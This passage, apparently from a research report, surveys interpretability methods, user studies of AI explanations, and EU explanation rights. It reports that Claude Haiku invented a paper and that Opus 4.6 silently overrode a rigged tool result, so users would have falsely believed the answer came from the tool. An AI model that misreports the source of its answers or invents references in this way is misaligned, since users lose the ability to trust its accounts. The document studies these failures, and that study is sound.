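One case is close to what an ordinary user might ask. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he did not write, but when asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

Lindsey and colleagues found features that cause the model to output that it can't answer. These features are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model lacked the information about his papers needed to answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names, the model eventually refused.

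Someone who received the false reference could understand this account and learn from it that a famous name makes the model more likely to invent an answer. The man with the two medicines may have had a similar problem if both are well known, but only a trace of his own conversation could show whether he did.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly judge that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from among these successes, and even in those cases, they think the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

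The method's biggest omission is attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words to draw on, which it takes as given. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that "B" came from a feature on the text just after the letter B, but not how the model had picked out 1945. Anthropic has since extended the method to trace some of how attention selects words, but many questions remain open.

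In other cases, error nodes hide the process. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also normally show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. In the case of the made-up reference, the inactive features were those for refusing to answer. The researchers found that mechanism by comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones.

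The links that the graphs do show are informative but not exact. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. The graph's predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

### Can a model report a thought that researchers planted?

Asking the model what is happening inside it would be far easier, if it could report this accurately. Checking its answer requires knowing the right one, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted the thought. His method, concept injection, adds the pattern of activity that represents a known concept to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Trials with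 no injection measure how often the model falsely reports one.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected a planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials, with almost no false alarms. A "yes" from these models is therefore good evidence that a concept was planted, but a "no" is only weak evidence that none was. If researchers plant a concept in 100 of 200 trials, the model will say "yes" in about 20 and "no" in about 180, and about 80 of those "no" answers will be wrong.

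How often a model detects a planted concept depends heavily on the prompt and on training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept while the model read an earlier message, then removed it before asking about it. The model hardly ever detected the concept when asked a plain question, but did so much more often when the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a still higher rate for a model trained specifically for the task.

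| Model and conditions | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% | About 0% |
| *Latent Introspection*, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| *Latent Introspection*, mechanism explained | 39.9% | About 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

Planting a concept can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) checks for this by asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and concludes that the yes-or-no test is unreliable in small models. In *Latent Introspection*, answers to unrelated questions shifted less than answers to the question about whether a concept had been planted, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the whole effect.

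*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes evidence that models can often notice a disturbance without identifying the concept, and then guess a common word. The paper also asks whether even accurate detection shows that a model represents its own state, or only that it reacts to an irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) more readily calls this introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and the change does not translate directly into the answer. Macar and colleagues found that this ability comes largely from the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant.

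In none of these experiments did researchers ask a model why it gave an ordinary answer. That may be harder for a model to explain, because it seems that much of its activity is not something it can report. Anthropic identified a set of internal patterns that Claude can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, but Claude doesn't use them for most of what it does, including recalling simple facts. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally. If the chatbot's "yes" about the medicines came from simple recall, it may be unable to report how it produced that answer.

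### Training models to describe their own computations

Models may do better with training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran interpretability experiments on a model and then trained copies of it, along with other models, to predict the results. They used three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates this internal feature?
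- How would the output change if this activation were replaced with one from another prompt?
- How would the answer change if this part of the prompt were removed?

The last is close to what a user wants to know. For example, it could show whether the man's remark about his sister changed the chatbot's answer.

The table shows results for the first question, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model being explained. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference description.

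| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, trained to explain | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, trained to explain | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family, trained to explain | 70.3 |
| Description of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 |

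Training made the largest difference. Li and colleagues also conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because the model did better than a much larger one. They found the same pattern for the other two kinds of question. But the closely related model did equally well here, so the advantage may come from similar internals rather than an ability to observe oneself. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it uses one shared model to describe the activations of several others and gets results competitive with models that explain themselves.

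The reference descriptions came from automated tools, so a model that matched them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no reference descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Their score is

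1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The idea is that the second copy can't rebuild what the text leaves out.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The method's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with replies left in the original language.

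In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for the earlier answer outweighed those for the tool's result. The user got a correct answer but would have been wrong to think it came from the tool.

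The descriptions also contain many false statements. Some are easy to spot because they mention things that aren't in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about specific details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby words were more often right than those that didn't. In one experiment, they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

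A describing model is a language model, so it can fill gaps with whatever sounds likely. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists this as one cause of plausible details that the activation doesn't support. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that explanations can reflect the describing model's processing instead of the processing they should explain.

Activation oracles, which answer specific questions about another model's activations, have similar problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave them with blind spots for particular concepts. The oracles' answers also come without a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence in a task where oracles had to recover a secret word. The best method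 was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one, which only works if the right answer is on the list.

### From a mechanism to a reason

The man with the medicines can't use any of these methods on a commercial chatbot, because only the company that runs it has access to its activations. Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic's work on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them on Claude. They can run similar experiments on open-weight models with free tools. A bank that screened applications with such a model could trace a refusal, but the applicant would have to trust the bank's account of what it found.

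These methods also take a lot of time and computing power. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person with the tools in place can usually understand a successful graph within one or two hours, before any further testing. Each graph explains a single token, and a paragraph of advice may contain a hundred. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the labour of grouping and labelling features. Natural language autoencoders are easier to read, but training one for a mid-sized open-weight model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The autoencoder also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a whole conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

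Someone also has to decide how much detail to keep. Ameisen and colleagues simplified one graph to four sizes. A graph's completeness score is roughly the share of important influences that its remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 nodes are too many for most readers. For the published diagrams, the researchers combine the nodes by hand into a few labelled boxes and leave out parts they consider necessary but uninteresting. They deliberately don't score these final versions. A user would therefore receive an explanation that had been shortened twice, the second time by human judgement.

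Even a short, accurate diagram may not give the person a reason. "A feature for sums near 92 was active" describes a cause, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the answer. "The model recognised both names but used no information about how the medicines interact" would be useful to the man because he would know not to rely on the "yes", though he still wouldn't know whether the medicines are safe together. In the case of the Russian replies, the internal descriptions guided the researchers towards the cause, but the most useful reason was the faulty training data.

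Internal evidence is most valuable when the cause doesn't appear in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of a different condition.

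The same could happen with a loan. If an application states a postcode, the bank can change it and run the model again, which takes less work than tracing. But a language model might infer the applicant's neighbourhood from her school and employer. No single edit to the application would isolate that inference, though suppressing the model's features for the neighbourhood might. If the refusal then became an approval, she would have a reason she could recognise and challenge.

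### Why partial evidence is still worth having

A method that works on a quarter of prompts, and omits much of what happens even then, can still help check a model's explanation. An intervention provides evidence that doesn't come from the model's own text, so it can contradict the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues could show that Haiku had not added numbers the way it described, although their own account of how it adds was incomplete.

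The evidence is much weaker when researchers find nothing. If a trace of the loan model shows no features for the applicant's neighbourhood, those features may still be hidden in the error nodes or in the attention. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that failing to find a problem in a safety check should reduce suspicion only slightly. A bank therefore could not use a clean trace to prove that the model had ignored where she lives.

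A successful intervention shows that features can affect an answer, but it may exaggerate how much they did so in the original conversation. Researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal activity to change the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues usually report the layer where the effect was largest. The researchers reduce the risk of reading too much into the results by labeling and grouping the features before testing them. Some predictions are also specific enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, as when activating the California features produced "Sacramento".

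Tracing is therefore a good way to test a particular claim about an answer, especially after easier tests have narrowed the possibilities. It makes the most sense when a company is investigating a failure that may affect many users, as Anthropic was with the Russian replies. The man asking about two medicines would get a safer and faster answer from a pharmacist.

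## Do explanations help people judge an answer?

The chatbot's reasons may affect what the man with the two medicines does next, whether or not they are faithful. Researchers who study readers like him measure at least four outcomes.

| Outcome | How studies measure it |
|---|---|
| Feeling that one understands | Ratings of clarity, helpfulness or confidence |
| Predicting the model | How often readers correctly say what the model would output for a related input |
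| Spotting errors | How often readers reject the model's wrong answers, and how often they accept its right ones |
| Deciding better | How often the reader's own final answer is right |

An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to pick the missing panel of a pattern in up to 16 visual puzzles each. The students first answered alone. They then saw an AI model's answer, followed by an explanation of it, and could change their own answer after each.

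| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

### Two rates instead of one

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, raises both shares. If the system is usually right, people's decisions will improve on average, even though they have become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

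Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, add a third measure:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Suppose someone judges 100 answers, half of them wrong, and accepts 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Her false trust is 20/60, or 33 per cent. If she accepts all 100, her false trust is 50 per cent. If she accepts only one answer and it is right, her false trust is zero, but she has rejected 49 right answers. Low false trust is therefore a good sign only if people also accept most of the right answers.

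### Eight exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer themselves. In a study published in May 2026, they gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone.

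There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided justification, which another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek V3

Palod and colleagues report accuracy (the share of all judgements that were correct), precision P (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall R (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, W, follows from the last two:

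W = R × (1 − P) / P

For the answer alone, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53 per cent. As a check, accuracy must equal (R + 1 − W) / 2, which is 53.8 per cent.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Precision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% |
| One-sided justification | 58.3% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% |
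| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% |

The paper also gives the last column directly, with figures that differ from these by about a point at most.

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace increased acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points but of wrong ones by only about 2, and it led to as many correct judgements as the arguments for and against. People who read the summary accepted more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. They also state that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest, at about 47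 per cent, in the group with no explanation.

People shown arguments for and against an answer did accept the smallest share of wrong answers. This matters when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would for the man with the medicines. They accepted 57.3 per cent of answers overall, the same as the group shown the answer alone, so the format did not simply make them more suspicious.

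The samples are too small to rank the formats. Each group made about 200 judgements, half of them about wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in accuracy (from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent) would be about −3 to +16 percentage points. For the change in the share of wrong answers accepted (from 53 to 47 per cent), it would be −20 to +7 points. The true intervals are wider because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. The paper's results section contains no significance tests. Reliably detecting a 6.6-point gain in accuracy would take about 110 people per group instead of 25.

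The study is better evidence that none of the formats helped very much. Guessing would have been right half the time, and people still misjudged two answers in five with the best formats. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, which is the man's position, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone, 56.7 per cent with arguments for and against, and 58.9 per cent with the trace.

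One of the study's examples suggests why arguments against an answer may be hard to use. R1 had solved an integral correctly, so DeepSeek V3 had no real error to point out. Instead, DeepSeek V3 listed mistakes that someone might make with this kind of problem, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who knows little calculus can't tell whether R1 made any of them.

### The explanations people found most helpful

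After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The share who said yes was 83.0 per cent for the one-sided justification, 72.4 per cent for arguments for and against, 64.0 per cent for the summary and 56.5 per cent for the trace.

A different model, instructed to defend R1's answer, wrote the most popular text, so that text could describe how R1 reached its answer only by luck. People gave the lowest rating to the trace, the only text R1 generated on the way to its answer. A trace may be unfaithful too, but these ratings clearly don't reflect where an explanation came from.

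Finding the reasoning trace helpful was not a sign that the answer was right. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. This doesn't show that feeling informed made people accept the answers, because they may have found the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer.

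*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which people rated, from 1 to 7, how well a response justified its answer. Their ratings were just as uninformative. Responses with explanations scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its explanations. Nine thought the explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how ChatGPT had arrived at its answers. The three who firmly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models.

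### Predicting what the model will answer

Explanations might help people predict a model's outputs even if they don't help them catch its mistakes. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Few of the five methods they tested clearly helped. LIME was one that did, on tabular data. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

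*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) used a similar design to study a language model's explanations of its own answers. The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or one extra correct prediction in 50. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. No group did the second phase without explanations, so some of that increase could come from people doing the same kind of task again.

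The benefit depended on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the question included extra facts relevant to the answer, but fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question. People did best when they could find a rule in the explanation and apply it to the new question. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. One reader noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

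Language models given the same prediction task gained far more from the explanations than people did. Hong and Roth report average gains of 30 to 32 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 to 16 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the Normalized Simulatability Gain, because researchers also calculated it with language models as the readers.

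People can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) therefore proposes a separate measure, called verifiability, of whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also make mistakes by using an explanation to answer a question it doesn't address. The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* showed this with SHAP values and counterfactuals, and most clearly with a set of curves, one for each feature, showing how an applicant's score would change if only that feature changed. All nine interviewees took the steepest or most striking curve to be the most important feature in the applicant's current score. They also assumed the same curves would hold for other applicants.

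Showing people more charts did not reliably correct their mistakes. When the interviewer showed all three explanations together, one person used the SHAP chart to confirm a wrong conclusion they had drawn from the curves. Another could not make sense of the SHAP chart and kept relying on the curves alone.

In the paper's online experiment, guidance corrected some of these mistakes for both curves and SHAP charts. The table shows how often people chose "cannot tell from this explanation" when that was the right response.

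| Earlier guidance | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note on what the chart shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chat system that also pointed out what the chart could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The same, plus another explanation that answered the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Pointing out an explanation's limits helped, and answering the person's original question as well helped more. The researchers suggest that contrasting the second explanation with the first makes the first one's limits easier to see. Even after full guidance, people drew an unsupported conclusion, or at least failed to recognise one, on more than a third of these questions. Explanation cards, which also state an explanation's limits, may therefore help some applicants and leave others with the same misreading.

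People did not seem to notice how much they had misunderstood. The three groups gave the charts similar ratings for ease of understanding, with no statistically significant difference, although their test results differed widely. People also misread the charts outside the test, since 77.5 per cent of the questions they typed into the chat systems could not be answered from the chart in front of them. A loan applicant with a single chart and nobody to ask would have to notice for herself that it could not answer her question.

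### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources work better than explanations. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing responses from an imaginary chatbot that was right half the time. The responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

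| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3 per cent of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6 per cent if it gave one.

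Which format is best depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right a share *a* of the time, and people go on behaving as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

- with sources only: 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)
- with sources and an explanation: 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57. If the chatbot is more accurate than that, adding the explanation leads to more right decisions overall, but people still catch fewer of the chatbot's errors. A company that measured only average accuracy would keep the explanation, but the man with the medicines might prefer to do without it, because one dangerous error could outweigh many small gains.

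Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those that chatbots cite.

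Contradictions in an explanation may also have helped people spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The two groups contained different questions, so something other than the contradictions may have contributed to the gap.

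### Evidence next to the answer

People rely on evidence more when they don't have to go looking for it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. People could use its verdict or say the claim needed more research. Two documents with the relevant evidence were one click away on the same screen.

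One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |

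People found the explanations more helpful than the verdict alone, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the system's verdicts. All three used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead people to rely on wrong answers if the evidence is available.

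The explanations replaced some of the reading. In the group without them, 83 per cent of people opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had them. The experiment also made it easy to be cautious, because people could ask for more research without having to do it. Outside an experiment, people might accept the verdict to avoid the extra work.

For the man with the medicines, the equivalent would be to show him the interactions sections of both official leaflets beside the chatbot's "yes". He could then compare the answer with something the chatbot didn't write, which he can't do with only the chatbot's explanation.

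Asking the chatbot more questions is a weaker check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people solving quizzes, summarising an article and planning a trip with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. Among people whose work contained more of the errors, some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the wrong information. This group also tended to copy whole sections at once, while people who took on fewer errors read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone read more slowly would prevent errors.

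### When explanations have helped

Cohen and colleagues found one task on which explanations clearly improved decisions. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Each group of 20 saw the answers with a different kind of support.

| Support | AI's right answers followed | AI's wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
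|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option, according to the AI | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above 60 per cent, which is what they would have got by always accepting its answer. But they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

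Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with visual puzzles and 100 other students. The students solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no statistically significant difference.

One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the answer. An explanation can point to a step in the argument, and the student can reread the question to see whether that step follows. With a visual puzzle, the student first has to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason, but they also used different models and explanations for the two tasks, so they can't tell which difference mattered. Their participants all studied science or technology, and may be better than most people at following a logical argument.

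The result fits the broader argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they rarely help people verify the AI's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* likewise concludes that making errors easier to spot requires information that comes from outside the model and suits the subject. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment supplied such information.

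Whether explanations appear to help also depends on what researchers compare them with. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with AI support that included explanations, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference, and the measured effect varied with the studies' risk of bias. In the case of the visual puzzles, researchers who compared students working alone with students who saw both an answer and an explanation would find a large benefit, and might credit the explanation with a gain that came from the answer.

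People may also need practice and feedback before they can use an explanation well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should explicitly consider how those people learn. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted words when it was right and punctuation marks when it was wrong, would be useless to people who never found out which outputs were right. A loan officer who follows borrowers over several years could learn which explanations go with bad loans. But the man with the medicines asks his question only once, and if he takes both and feels fine, he still won't know whether the chatbot's reasons were sound.

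## What must an affected person be told, and can they check it?

Laws in the European Union and the United States often require a lender that refuses the loan applicant to tell her why. These laws cover decisions about people, so they offer little to the man with the two medicines, since the chatbot answered his question but made no decision about him. Even the applicant may be unable to check whether the explanation she gets is true.

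### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already met its obligation.

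There were also signs that the information was false. The score CK received showed very good credit standing, but the phone company had refused her because it considered her unable to pay €10 a month. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed to know. This included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

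The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her personal data the company used. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its system is complicated.

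The court reasoned that an explanation should let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do if they don't understand the explanation. Giving them the algorithm or a detailed description of every step therefore does not satisfy the duty to explain. A complex formula may describe the decision accurately and still be legally inadequate. A points table that fits on a page might pass, since the court objected to complexity and length.

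The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. It did not require such a statement or specify which changes the company should describe. CK might be told either that she would have got the contract if she lived at another address or that she would have got it if she were ten years older. Both explanations could be true, but they would give her different grounds for complaint.

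Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The court rejected this general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

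The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice's answer only partly helped her. An explanation of a procedure that the company did not "actually" apply breaks the law, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the real assessment and the result she received. She can also check her own data under another part of the GDPR. But the Court of Justice did not give her a general right to the formula or the list of other scores. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it left the dispute itself to the national court, more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour.

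The right applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier judgment from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, means that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. This largely prevents a scoring company from arguing that it only supplies a number and that its client decides.

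### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people with the help of AI. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's page *Article 86*, it applies when three conditions are met:

- An organisation made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.
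- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank would have to tell the loan applicant whether her score determined the outcome or was one of several factors a loan officer considered. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. Article 86 would therefore mainly cover decisions in which a score helped but was not decisive.

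It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer protection, told consumers that the right would start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Those sections cover how to classify systems as high-risk, what requirements the systems must meet, and what the organisations that make and use them must do. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

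Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part. A bank could argue that these systems are not legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle for her. If a high-risk system was in service before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date. "Operators" includes organisations that use these systems, such as banks. Read literally, Article 86 doesn't cover a scoring model in use today, and will cover it after December 2027 only if the bank significantly changes its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

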